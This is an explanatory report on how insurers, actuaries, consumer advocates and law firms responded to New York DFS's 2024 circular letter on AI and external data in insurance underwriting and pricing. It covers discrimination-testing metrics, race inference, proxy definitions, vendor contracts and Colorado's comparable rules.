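# Industry and consumer responses to New York's 2024 circular letter on insurers' use of AI

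## The draft circular letter and who commented on it

In underwriting, insurers decide whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. In pricing, they set the premium. Insurers long based both on fairly settled kinds of information, such as medical exams for life insurance and driving records for car insurance. Many now also buy other data about applicants from outside vendors and run it through predictive models. On January 17, 2024, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates insurers in the state, published a proposed circular letter on this practice. DFS, led by Superintendent Adrienne Harris, took comments until March 17 and issued the final text on July 11 as Insurance Circular Letter No. 7.

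*NY regulators focus on potential for AI discrimination by insurers* (Hilton, 2024) cited a survey in which 88% of auto insurers and 70% of home insurers said they were using AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. DFS acknowledged that the new tools could make underwriting simpler and more accurate. But Carrier Management reported that DFS was concerned that self-learning systems might increase unlawful discrimination, and that external data varies in accuracy and may come from sources not subject to consumer-protection rules.

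### Guidance that does not change the law

A circular letter does not change statutes or regulations. According to Debevoise's *The NYDFS Plans to Impose Significant Obligations on Insurers Using AI* (2024), a law firm's note on the draft, DFS uses such letters to tell insurers how it reads existing law, which industry practices it wants changed and what it expects of them. An insurer that departs from a letter therefore breaks the law only if its conduct also violates a statute or regulation.

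Insurers still heed the letters, and the most obvious reason is that DFS examines insurers. In the draft, DFS reminded them that it may review their use of AI systems and external data during regular or targeted examinations under section 309 of the Insurance Law, or demand a special report under section 308. Debevoise adds that circular letters often indicate where DFS means to enforce, and that courts have historically given some deference to its reading of the laws it administers. An insurer that reads the law differently would have to defend its reading to an examiner first, and then perhaps to a judge inclined to give DFS's view some weight. This explains why a law firm could write in the same note that the letter changes no law and that it imposes "significant obligations".

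The draft covered every insurer with a New York license, licensed fraternal benefit societies, and the New York State Insurance Fund. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NYDFS Draft Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance Underwriting and Pricing* (2024) notes that this included companies based in other states, but not those that write New York coverage only on an excess and surplus lines basis, without a New York license. In July DFS added health maintenance organizations and non-profit health service corporations.

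### What the draft took from the 2019 circular

DFS had issued guidance on external data once before, in January 2019, when it published Insurance Circular Letter No. 1 after an investigation into life insurers' underwriting. According to *Insurers in the Crosshairs*, a Workforce Bulletin post by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, the letter was based on a finding that external data had a "strong potential to mask" discrimination that New York law prohibits. Sullivan & Cromwell describe DFS as the first state insurance regulator to take up the subject.

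The 2019 letter covered only life insurance underwriting. In it, DFS warned insurers about unlawful discrimination and told them to be open with consumers about the data behind a decision. The 2024 draft kept both concerns and extended them to all lines of insurance and to pricing. It addressed AI systems by name and added statistical testing and a long set of expectations about governance and record-keeping. It also clarified what life insurers should tell applicants about accelerated underwriting, a faster process that uses data and algorithms instead of the traditional medical review.

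### Key terms

DFS defined an AI system as "any machine-based system designed to perform functions normally associated with human intelligence", giving reasoning, learning and self-improvement as examples. The system falls under the letter if an insurer uses it, in whole or in part, for any of these purposes:

- to supplement traditional medical, property or casualty underwriting or pricing;
- to stand in for that traditional underwriting or pricing;
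- to establish "lifestyle indicators" that may contribute to the assessment of an applicant.

The definition of external data is nearly identical to that of AI systems, except that it refers to "data or information" instead of a machine. DFS excluded motor vehicle reports, criminal history searches and the information exchange that MIB Group runs for its member insurers. It did not say what counts as a lifestyle indicator, whereas Colorado's rule lists examples such as social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership and education.

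DFS changed both definitions slightly in July. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) shows that DFS replaced "establish" with "identify", added prescription drug data to the carve-outs, and changed "medical" to "health, life" in the definition of an AI system. DFS left "medical" in the definition of external data, which Debevoise considers an oversight because New York's Insurance Law has no category called medical insurance.

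A protected class is a group defined by a trait on which the law forbids insurers to discriminate. The draft pointed to Article 26 of the Insurance Law, whose list includes race, color, creed, national origin, disability, sex and marital status. The list also has less expected entries, such as domestic abuse victims, living organ donors and past lawful travel, according to *AI in Insurance Update*, a note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024).

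Unfair discrimination is a separate and older idea in insurance. Insurance depends on telling risks apart, so the law allows some differences in treatment. It forbids insurers to treat people who pose similar risks differently without an actuarial reason. A life insurer may charge a smoker more than a non-smoker because smokers die younger, but it may not charge two non-smokers of the same age and health different premiums for reasons unrelated to risk. A variable that predicts losses accurately can pass this actuarial test and still raise premiums for one racial group more than for others.

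### What DFS asked insurers to do

The draft ran to 46 numbered points, and its main demands came under three heads: fairness, governance and risk management, and transparency.

On fairness, DFS wrote that an insurer should not use an AI system or external data unless it could establish that the source or model was in no way based on a protected class. The insurer should also be able to show a "clear, empirical, statistically significant, rational" link between each variable and the risk, and that external data did not act as a proxy, or stand-in, for membership in a protected class. Before using the tool, the insurer should carry out a comprehensive assessment for discrimination. If the tool had unequal effects that the insurer could justify, the final step was to search for a less discriminatory alternative. The insurer should also be able to explain at any time how its system worked.

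Under the draft's governance section, an insurer's board would be responsible for oversight and senior management for daily implementation. DFS expected insurers to have written policies that the board or senior management approved every year, train staff, give internal audit a role, and keep an inventory of every AI system in use, in development or recently retired. An insurer would remain responsible for tools it bought from a vendor and could not rely solely on the vendor's word that the tools did not discriminate.

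Under the draft's transparency provisions, an insurer that made an adverse decision would have to give the applicant or policyholder its specific reasons and the source of the information behind them. It would also have to disclose whether it used AI systems or outside data, and explain how to request the data that produced the decision.

DFS softened these demands by recognizing that no single approach would fit every company. It asked each insurer for an approach "reasonable and appropriate" to its business model and the risks of the tools. It was hard to tell how far this relaxed the specific demands. Debevoise thought a risk-based approach should exempt low-risk uses from statistical testing, but could not find a clear exemption in the draft.

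### The yardsticks: the NAIC and Colorado

Readers of the draft compared it with two other sets of rules. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, had adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin calls for a written governance program, lists the records that examiners may request, and applies only in states that adopt it. Colorado had passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through external data and the models that use it. Its insurance division followed with a governance regulation for life insurers in 2023 and a draft regulation on statistical testing.

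Sullivan & Cromwell, writing the day after DFS published the draft, found that it went beyond the NAIC bulletin and Colorado's governance regulation in important ways. DFS wanted insurers to establish that a tool did not discriminate before using it, whereas other regulators forbade unfairly discriminatory results. DFS also required a qualitative explanation of how the system worked, which regulators elsewhere had generally not done. And because an insurer could not use a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse, it would in effect have to investigate how the vendor's product worked. The draft was narrower in scope, covering only underwriting and pricing, while the bulletin and the Colorado regulation also reach other insurance practices, such as marketing and claims.

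### First statements, January 2024

The earliest industry responses were polite and made few commitments. Ellen Melchionni, president of the New York Insurance Association, said in a statement to Insurance Journal, carried by Carrier Management, that it was important that DFS had issued the letter as a proposal and was encouraging feedback. She said she looked forward to working with the department so that innovation could benefit both consumers and insurers.

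The Life Insurance Council of New York (LICONY), which represents life insurers in the state, sent Hilton a statement on the day the draft came out. It supported the aim of keeping AI from producing outcomes "that otherwise would be prohibited by law" and mentioned the efficiencies and consumer benefits of responsible use. LICONY endorsed existing prohibitions but took no position on whether insurers should have to test for unequal effects or look for alternatives. Neither group had had time to read the draft closely, so the two statements are poor evidence of their views on particular provisions.

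Birny Birnbaum, executive director of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, was much more definite. He told Hilton that the draft was the guidance the NAIC "should have produced" because DFS acknowledged structural racism and the unintentional bias that historical data carries into models, and then directed insurers to test for it. He saw this as the logical follow-through on what insurers had said about systemic racism after the murder of George Floyd and on the AI principles the NAIC adopted in August 2020, which encouraged insurers to take proactive steps against proxy discrimination. Consumer advocates complained that little had happened since.

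### The comments themselves

DFS received comments from insurers, trade associations, advisory firms, universities and the broader public, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). Two of the comment letters are available in full.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), a professional association with 20,000 members that sets standards for actuaries in the United States, commented on March 14. Susan Kent, Kirsten Pedersen and Barbara Klever signed the comments for its casualty, life and health practice councils. The Academy supported the effort to curb methods that reflect systemic bias, and most of its 18 numbered comments asked DFS to define a term or explain how an insurer could comply. On the letter's scope, the health council said that major medical insurers mostly underwrite groups and set premiums from a pool of risks,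 so guidance written for decisions about individuals suited them poorly and seemed more appropriate for disability income or long-term care insurance. The life subcommittee welcomed the letter's clarifications of the 2019 circular and urged DFS to add them to that circular too.

The casualty committee asked how DFS would protect proprietary information that insurers submitted. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under the final text, DFS guarantees no confidentiality beyond the exceptions in the state's Freedom of Information Law, and that an insurer should request that protection when it submits the material.

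Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, sent a letter on March 15 signed by Jennifer Chien, its senior policy counsel for financial fairness. Chien commended DFS and asked it to go further. She described an investigation by Consumer Reports and the news outlet The Markup into a pricing algorithm that Allstate proposed for auto insurance. The algorithm seemed to estimate how much a customer would pay before leaving, rather than how much risk the customer posed. Chien also wanted the safeguards to cover marketing, claims and fraud monitoring, and cited a lawsuit alleging that State Farm's fraud-detection software had a disparate impact on Black customers. The final circular, like the draft, covers only underwriting and pricing.

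Neither letter comes from an insurer or an insurers' trade group, which leaves a large gap in the public record. No comment letter on the draft has surfaced from the two national property and casualty groups, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), or from the American Council of Life Insurers or LICONY. Nor has one surfaced from the agents' groups PIANY and Big I New York, the Consumer Data Industry Association, the Electronic Privacy Information Center or Birnbaum's own organization. It is unclear whether the New York Insurance Association or individual data vendors wrote to DFS.

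Other groups could easily have commented without leaving a public record, because DFS took comments by email and the two available letters are on the websites of the organizations that wrote them. Some trade associations did comment, since DFS counted them among its correspondents. What APCIA or NAMIC said about AI rules in other settings doesn't show what, if anything, they told New York.

For many objections, the only evidence is DFS's reply in the opening section of the final letter, as law firms report it. For example, Mayer Brown reports that DFS declined to change the draft's expectations of boards and senior managers. DFS reasoned that both are responsible for overall outcomes but not for day-to-day implementation, and that this matched its long-standing supervisory approach. Evidently someone had complained that the draft involved directors or executives too much in daily operations.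 It could have been one insurer or most of the industry, and the supporting argument is lost. DFS's reply was also not quite consistent with the letter, since Workforce Bulletin's *Insurers in the Crosshairs Part II* notes that both the draft and the final version make senior management responsible for day-to-day implementation.

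## Objections to the discrimination tests and what the final text requires

Both available comment letters deal at length with the comprehensive assessment that DFS expects before an insurer uses a tool. In the final text, as Debevoise sets it out, the assessment has three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether the tool has disproportionate adverse effects in underwriting or pricing, either on a protected class or on "similarly situated" customers, meaning people who pose similar risks. If there is no prima facie (first-glance) sign of such an effect, the assessment ends.
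2. If there is one, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds none, it changes how it uses the tool and goes back to step 1.
3. If it does find an explanation, it searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If one exists, the insurer changes its use of the tool accordingly and again returns to step 1. If none exists, it may keep the tool, but it should monitor the risks and repeat the search at least once a year.

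Consumer Reports recognized the sequence from disparate impact law, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, regardless of intent. Courts and regulators already use similar tests in employment, housing and credit. A variable may pass step 2 because it predicts losses well, but the insurer still has to look for a substitute.

The draft already contained all three steps, which Debevoise and Alvarez and colleagues both described in January. In July DFS added a return to step 1 after a less discriminatory change, a yearly repeat of the search, and a limit on the data insurers need for testing. Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) described the result as more detailed, with the basic framework unchanged. Some of the added detail may respond to the American Academy of Actuaries, which had found the draft's if/then constructions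 "slightly confusing" and sent DFS a reorganized version.

### The metrics and the missing threshold

DFS encourages insurers to use more than one statistic and suggests six. To illustrate some of them, suppose an insurer receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 80 from group A and 60 from group B.

The adverse impact ratio divides group B's approval rate by group A's. Here that is 60% divided by 80%, or 0.75. The denials odds ratio does the same with the odds of rejection. The insurer rejects 40 people and approves 60 in group B, so the odds are 0.67. It rejects 20 and approves 80 in group A, so the odds are 0.25, and the ratio is about 2.7. A Z-test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. The Z value here is about 3.1, well above the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. With only 20 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, it would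 be about 1.4, and chance could easily explain the gap.

T-tests do the same for averages, such as the average premium, and the standardized mean difference measures the size of the gap between averages. Marginal effects show how much a small change in one input alters the chance of a bad outcome. The last item, "drivers of disparity", covers techniques for tracing a gap to particular variables.

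DFS sets no threshold for any of these figures, so the circular does not establish whether a ratio of 0.75 or an odds ratio of 2.7 counts as a disproportionate adverse effect. The choice of metric can matter as much as the threshold. If the insurer approved 99% of group A and 97% of group B, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.98, which suggests little disparity, but the odds ratio for denial would be about 3.1, worse than in the first example.

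The American Academy of Actuaries had asked how large a disparity must be before it counts as material, since any variable will affect some protected classes a little differently from others. It also offered DFS a replacement term, "disproportionate impact", which actuaries use for rates that are higher or lower for a protected class after controlling for other differences between the groups. In the example, if group B were older on average, age would account for part of the gap, and the raw ratio of 0.75 would overstate the disparity that remains.

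DFS kept its own term. Workforce Bulletin reports that DFS also left insurers to set "the appropriate sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof" based on the product and its use. Alvarez and colleagues take this to include the statistical threshold for unfair discrimination. An insurer can therefore choose a threshold that suits its business, but has no assurance that a DFS examiner will accept it.

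### Testing without data on race or creed

To compare approval rates by group, an insurer has to know who belongs to which group. The American Academy of Actuaries told DFS that insurers do not collect this information or are prohibited from collecting it, and named creed, national origin, religion and gender identity among the difficult categories. Debevoise points to a 1964 New York circular letter that DFS lists as a ban on inquiries about race, color, creed or national origin in insurance forms and reports. In January Debevoise had asked how an insurer could tell whether social media data stood in for national origin, or whether a model disadvantaged victims of domestic violence, if it did not know which customers were in those groups.

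DFS narrowed the testing requirement but did not accept that the gap made testing impossible, Workforce Bulletin reports. An insurer needs to test only for classes whose membership it can determine from available data or reasonably infer "using accepted statistical methodologies". DFS does not expect it to collect anything more from or about individuals. According to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*, DFS also confirmed that insurers may infer protected class status for the limited purpose of these tests. Without that confirmation, a cautious compliance officer could have read DFS's instruction not to base a model on a protected class in any way as a reason not to estimate anyone's race at all.

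The best-known method of inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from the racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with that surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighborhood holds four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds that the applicant is Black then rise from even to 4 to 1, which raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. A variant of the method also uses first names. Alvarez and colleagues note that DFS mentions surname geocoding but explicitly declines to endorse any method.

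The output is a probability, so some people are put in the wrong group, which distorts the test. Suppose that one in five members of each inferred group in the earlier example belongs to the other, and that these mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved. The insurer would then measure approval rates of 76% and 64% instead of 80% and 60%, and the adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. Real mistakes are probably related to approval, because they depend partly on neighborhood, which can also affect insurance decisions. They could therefore hide a disparity or exaggerate one.

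The actuaries had wanted guidance on this problem, including how well different algorithms infer race and how their errors could change a test's conclusions. They also worried that no clear standards governed the vendors who sell inferred data. DFS left the choice of method to insurers.

Debevoise concludes that, in practice, the tests are limited to race and perhaps sex. The law still forbids insurers to discriminate against domestic violence victims or living organ donors, but nobody can identify them from a name and address, so an insurer without other data on them has nothing to test. Workforce Bulletin also questions what "available" data means, which could matter when a vendor already has data about a protected class and the insurer would only need to ask for it.

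### When a correlated variable is a proxy

The draft required insurers to show that external data was not a proxy for a protected class. The American Academy of Actuaries agreed that proxies are unacceptable, but warned that people sometimes wrongly take the word to mean "correlated". It asked DFS to define "proxy" or to use "statistical proxy" instead, meaning a variable that gets "all or some" of its power to predict losses from its correlation with a protected class.

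Suppose customers with a certain shopping habit file 20% more claims, and the habit is more common in one racial group. An analyst can add race to the model to test whthe habit is standing in for it. If the habit's effect drops to almost nothing, it was standing in for race, and the Academy's definition counts it as a proxy. If the effect stays near 20%, the habit predicts claims independently of race, so it isn't a proxy under that definition, even though it still correlates with race.

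DFS did not adopt this distinction. In the final text, it treats "correlated with" and "a proxy for" as equivalent. It asks insurers to evaluate how far external data correlates with membership of a protected class in a way "that may result in unfair discrimination". An insurer that finds such a correlation should consider whether using the data is "required by a legitimate business necessity".

Law firms disagree about how much the final text requires. Mayer Brown calls the change a relaxation because an insurer must evaluate the correlation but no longer has an affirmative duty to demonstrate that its data is not a proxy. Alvarez and colleagues still write that insurers should demonstrate that external data does not serve as a legally prohibited proxy. Alston & Bird thinks the burden seems lighter because insurers can rely on data they already have or can infer.

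Debevoise concedes that some may read the new wording as an expansion that covers every correlated input, however well it predicts risk. But it argues that the phrase "that may result in unfair discrimination" limits proxies to inputs that get their predictive power "largely" from their association with a protected class. On this reading, an input that still predicts losses in a test that controls for the class would not be a proxy. This is close to what the actuaries asked for, although a variable that got a small part of its predictive power from race would be a proxy under the Academy's definition and probably not under Debevoise's.

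The narrower reading fits the actuarial side of insurance law but not so easily the circular's wording. DFS treated correlation and proxy as the same thing, and asked about business necessity wherever "such correlations" appear. The choice of reading also matters less in practice than it seems to, because a variable that is not a proxy can still have disproportionate effects and so has to go through the three-step assessment anyway. Under the broader reading, the insurer would also have to consider whether it needs the variable, which sounds like a harder standard than having a legitimate explanation for its effects.

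### Underwriting, pricing and low-risk tools

The American Academy of Actuaries also suggested separate tests for underwriting and pricing. For pricing, an insurer can compare loss ratios, the share of premiums it pays out in claims. If it pays out 60 cents of each premium dollar for one racial group and 70 cents for another, the first group is paying more relative to its claims. The Academy did not see an equally clear test for underwriting. One difficulty is that rejected applicants never file claims with the insurer, so it cannot check whether the rejections were justified. DFS nevertheless kept the same three steps for underwriting and pricing.

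Debevoise, which wanted an exemption for low-risk tools, had also suggested a compromise in January under which insurers could begin with a qualitative review and run statistical tests only if that review raised concerns. In July, Debevoise wrote that the final text "arguably foreclosed" such an exemption because the testing procedure has no exception for minor uses, even though DFS kept its general language about a risk-based approach.

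DFS left insurers some room to scale their testing. It lets them set their own standards of proof, and Alvarez and colleagues note that the documentation of testing should be proportionate to the complexity and materiality of the external data. When commenters said that commercial property and casualty insurance and group life insurance may not directly affect consumers, DFS replied that they sometimes do, and gave the example of commercial policies for sole proprietors. An insurer could reasonably conclude that a simple test is enough for a minor tool, but running no test would be harder to defend.

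### The search for less discriminatory models

Consumer advocates made the opposite complaint, that DFS would let insurers stop too early. Consumer Reports based its argument on "model multiplicity", the finding that many models can perform a task equally well. It quoted a 2023 paper by Emily Black and colleagues, which concluded that a less discriminatory algorithm exists "in almost all cases". If that is right, insurers hardly need to ask whether an alternative exists. Consumer Reports wanted DFS to make insurers go directly to step 3 and search throughout a model's development, when they are already comparing candidates and making adjustments.

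Suppose the insurer in the earlier example could build a second model that predicts claims just as well but approves 78% of group A and 70% of group B, raising the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.90. Under the Consumer Reports proposal, the insurer should look for that model from the start. Under the circular, it has to search only after it has classed 0.75 as disproportionate and then found a legitimate explanation for the gap. Because the circular sets no threshold, an insurer that chooses 0.7 can stop at step 1 and never find the better model.

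The proposal also has weaknesses. Whether two models are "equally" accurate depends on the measure and the data, and a model that narrows the gap for one group may widen it for another. An insurer that buys a finished model from a vendor may be unable to build alternatives. Consumer Reports acknowledged that research on how to search for alternatives was limited and that good practices were only beginning to emerge. It asked DFS for guidance on search techniques, suitable measures of fairness and how far insurers should go in reducing disparities.

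DFS kept the order of the steps. The yearly repetition it added in July partly provides the ongoing search that Consumer Reports wanted, but it applies only to insurers that have already reached step 3 and found nothing better.

### How often insurers should test

Law firms differ on how often the final text calls for testing. Debevoise says insurers should test before putting an AI system into production and "at least annually thereafter". Mayer Brown, quoting the circular, says "regular cadence thereafter", and Alvarez and colleagues use nearly the same words. All three say insurers should also test again after material changes. The January analyses show that the draft already called for a "regular cadence".

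Mayer Brown's account is probably the accurate one, because it quotes the phrase and explains where a yearly interval does appear. The interval appears in the repeated search for alternatives and in the list of records that an insurer may keep. That list includes a description of tests "conducted at least annually" to assess a model's output and detect drift, a gradual change in how the model behaves. The same item in the draft said "periodically", according to Debevoise. DFS thus tightened the example in the record-keeping list but left the general rule for discrimination testing flexible. An insurer that tested every two years could argue that this was a regular cadence, but its records would fall short of the ones DFS describes, so annual testing is safer.

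### Colorado's numerical test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft regulation from September 2023, is an example of a rule with fixed thresholds. It covers only race and ethnicity in life insurance underwriting. Insurers would have to estimate whether each applicant was Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white, using the version of surname geocoding that includes first names. They would then compare approval rates across these groups using a regression, which could control for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use.

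If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by a statistically significant amount, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to find out which variables were responsible. A similar test would apply to premiums per $1,000 of coverage, with a threshold of 5%. Under the approval test, the 20-point gap in the earlier example would lead to further testing unless factors such as age accounted for it. The gap between 99% and 97% would not, even though its odds ratio is higher.

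The follow-up test resembles the check for a statistical proxy. The insurer fits one model without estimated race and another with it, then compares the weight of each external variable in the two models. If a variable's weight differs at all, Colorado would deem the variable unfairly discriminatory and require the insurer to fix the problem immediately. Read literally, this is very strict, because adding race to a model usually shifts the weight of any variable that correlates with it, even if only slightly. Colorado's draft also gives insurers no chance to offer a legitimate explanation. New York's approach gives insurers much more freedom, but under Colorado's they would at least know when they had passed.

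Colorado has not adopted the test. Under the draft regulation, the first reports would have been due on April 1, 2024 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023). In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of a testing rule (Willkie, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). By April 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance was also preparing to collect data for a testing rule on private auto insurance (American Academy of Actuaries, *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call*, 2025).

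In August 2025 Colorado's insurance division extended its governance regulation to auto and health insurers and required them to remedy any unfair discrimination that its quantitative tests detect, but it had still not set those tests. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) found no update to the 2023 draft of the tests and objected that estimating race from names and addresses introduces a significant error rate.

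Colorado required insurers to describe their tests in reports to its Division of Insurance, but they could not comply because the division had not adopted a testing rule. The division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from including the description in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said it would be expected in later years. The division dropped that deadline when it reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers until the division adopts testing rules for each line.

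## Disputes over unclear terms, outside vendors and consumer notices

The draft circular did not make clear whether it covered some very common tools, which insurers need to know before testing them. In a note on JD Supra, the law firm Clark Hill and the broker Howden Tiger called the draft "long on compliance requirements but short on specifics".

### Predictive models and credit scores

The American Academy of Actuaries asked DFS whether ordinary predictive models count as AI systems. In a conventional pricing model, a statistician chooses the variables and a computer calculates each one's weight. Refitting the model to new data improves it, which resembles the "self-improvement" in DFS's definition, but people still make the main decisions. The Academy suggested that DFS list common techniques and state whether each was an AI system.

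DFS kept its broad definition without adding such a list. It did settle whether the guidance covers AI systems that use no external data, a related question that Debevoise had raised about the draft in January. DFS wrote in the opening section of the final text that it intended to cover such systems. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) infers that the guidance may apply even to a system that uses only motor vehicle reports or other sources that DFS excludes from external data.

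It is unclear whether the circular's discrimination tests cover conventional models. Mayer Brown and Alvarez and colleagues both describe the circular as setting expectations for external data, AI systems and "other predictive models", which suggests that DFS meant to include conventional models. But the discrimination tests apply to external data and AI systems, so an insurer could argue that they don't cover a conventional model that uses only traditional data.

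That makes the meaning of "traditional" important. The Academy's casualty committee pointed out that car insurers have for decades used a customer's location, previous insurer and credit-based insurance score, which predicts claims from credit history. Many people would call these traditional, yet DFS had excluded motor vehicle reports by name but not these.

According to Locke Lord (2024), DFS declined to define "traditional underwriting", reasoning that it does not include external data or AI systems as the circular defines them. But DFS defines external data partly as information that supplements or stands in for traditional underwriting, so each term depends on the other. An insurer that doesn't know whether a credit score counts as traditional can't use the circular's definitions to find out.

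In July, DFS added prescription drug data to the list of exclusions from external data but did not add credit scores, even though the Academy had named them. It is therefore safer to assume that credit scores count as external data and need testing.

In *Testimony of Chuck Bell*, Bell (2025), programs director for advocacy at Consumer Reports, told two committees of the New York State Assembly that credit history can serve as a proxy for race and income. He cited prices that Consumer Reports published in 2015. In New York, the top car insurers charged an average of $3,162 to drivers with a clean record and poor credit, but $2,573 to drivers with a drunk-driving conviction and excellent credit. These prices alone don't prove that credit history is a proxy, and insurers could answer that it predicts claims. But if using credit history did have disproportionate effects, the three-step assessment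 would require insurers to support that answer and then look for a less discriminatory substitute.

### Undefined discrimination and the "logical relationship"

The Academy also asked DFS to define "unfair discrimination" and "unlawful discrimination" so that insurers could tell them apart. It had noticed that one provision of the draft referred to the protected classes in Article 26 of the Insurance Law, while another referred to state and federal laws with different lists. Workforce Bulletin reports that DFS declined to define either term because various state and federal laws already defined them.

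DFS had some reason to answer this way, because a circular letter can't change the law and a new definition might have conflicted with a statute. But the relevant rules are spread across the Insurance Law. When Asrow (2025), DFS's acting superintendent, testified to the same Assembly committees, she cited Article 26 and four other sections as the basis for the fairness provisions. One of the four, section 2303, concerns property and casualty rates. The Academy had hoped DFS would specify which rule applies to which product, but an insurer that sells several kinds of coverage still has to work that out itself.

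DFS changed what insurers must be able to explain about their variables. In the draft, DFS wanted an "intuitive logical relationship" between each variable and the customer's risk. Annual mileage has one, because people who drive more have more chances to crash. The number of email addresses a customer has used might predict claims equally well, but few people would find the connection intuitive.

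The Academy proposed the term "rational explanation", from an NAIC white paper. It means a plausible account of how a variable contributes to the risk, in language that a consumer or other educated layperson can readily understand. The account doesn't have to prove causation, but it should give confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

DFS simply dropped the word "intuitive". This probably helps insurers, since an explanation may be logical even if only a specialist can follow it. The Academy's version would have been stricter than DFS's in one respect, because it kept a layperson's understanding as a test. It would also have been clearer, since none of the law firms reports any guidance on what makes a relationship logical.

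Consumer Reports wanted DFS to go further into how models work and asked when after-the-fact estimates of why a model produced a result would be good enough. Analysts need separate techniques to make these estimates for models too complex to read directly, and the estimates can be rough. Consumer Reports pointed to the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which wants insurers to use directly explainable models as far as possible, particularly for decisions that significantly affect consumers. DFS kept the requirement that insurers be able to explain at all times how their systems operate, but apparently did not answer the question. It mentions some after-the-fact techniques only as ways to trace a disparity to particular variables.

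### Which insurers and decisions the circular covers

DFS extended the circular to health maintenance organizations and non-profit health service corporations (known as Article 43 corporations). The extension left out the public programs Child Health Plus, the Essential Plan and Medicaid managed care, according to Alvarez and colleagues.

The wider scope did not resolve the Academy's objection that major medical insurers mostly set premiums for pools of people. If an insurer charges everyone in a pool the same rate, comparing individual premiums by race reveals little.

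It was also unclear whether the draft covered commercial insurance. Debevoise observed that DFS discussed benefits and harms to consumers in the draft but also cited section 2303, which is not limited to consumer policies. In its reply about sole proprietors, DFS ruled out a blanket exemption for commercial and group life insurance but let insurers set standards of proof for each product. An insurer could reasonably test a tool for pricing a self-employed plumber's policy more thoroughly than one for pricing an airline's.

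Consumer Reports wanted the circular extended much further, to claims, marketing and fraud monitoring. The JD Supra note supports its case by describing marketing and claims as the areas where insurers had used AI most widely. Bailey (2024), in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, cited a lawsuit alleging that the health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to reject more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, with an average review time of 1.2 seconds. A New York insurer using a similar tool would still have to obey the general laws on claims handling, but it would not have to run the circular's discrimination tests on the tool.

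The law firms report no reply from DFS to this request. In December 2025, Bell repeated the request to the legislature as well as DFS.

### When a vendor refuses

Someone evidently objected to the rule that insurers are responsible for the data and models they buy, because Mayer Brown reports that DFS declined to change its expectations for overseeing vendors and called them consistent with its long-standing supervisory approach. The Academy instead supported the main vendor provision because it matched actuaries' professional responsibilities.

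No company that sells underwriting data or models appears to have commented publicly on the draft. The closest to a vendor's view is Bailey's interview with Phillip Dawson, head of AI policy at Armilla, which has developed a platform for verifying AI systems. Dawson said that insurers "need to audit and test those systems" and found the detailed duties for vendors' tools the most striking part of the draft. Armilla could gain business from a rule that makes insurers test what they buy, so Dawson's approval is poor evidence of how data vendors felt.

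DFS did make one addition, a new point 37 that asks insurers to include two terms in vendor contracts "where appropriate and available". One gives the insurer the right to audit the vendor or receive reports from a qualified auditor. The other requires the vendor to cooperate when a regulator asks about the insurer's use of the vendor's product. Alvarez and colleagues trace the provision to the NAIC model bulletin. According to *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), more than half of the states have adopted the bulletin or similar guidance. A vendor that sells nationally has therefore probably received the same request from insurers in other states.

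The letter calls for these vendor contract terms only "where appropriate and available," so a contract without them does not automatically depart from the circular. Alston & Bird's shorter post includes that qualifier, but its longer note omits it and describes an "explicit requirement" to include the terms. Asrow repeated the qualifier in December 2025.

Suppose a vendor sells a score that predicts claims and refuses both contract terms. If the insurer has asked for them and no comparable vendor offers them, it has a good argument that they were not available. The insurer can also do some of the testing without the vendor's help. It knows each applicant's score and its own decision, so it can compare approval rates by applicants' estimated race. Once it has claims data, it can check whether the score still predicts claims after controlling for race.

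Other duties are much harder to meet. Without knowing the inputs, the insurer can't explain how the score works, show a logical relationship between each variable and the risk, or tell a rejected applicant exactly where the damaging information came from. It also can't adjust the vendor's model to make it less discriminatory, although it could give the score less weight or try a competitor's product. Point 37 doesn't excuse any of these failures. If the vendor won't supply enough information in another way, the insurer should stop using the score.

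An outside auditor's report could be a compromise, because the vendor would not have to show its model to every customer. The insurer would still need enough detail in the report to explain individual decisions. Locke Lord notes that DFS expects due diligence to match the risks of the vendor's tool, so a low-risk tool may need less investigation. The circular is addressed to insurers and gives DFS no new power over vendors. A large insurer may be able to threaten to take its business elsewhere, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's terms or do without the product.

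### Boards and confidential test results

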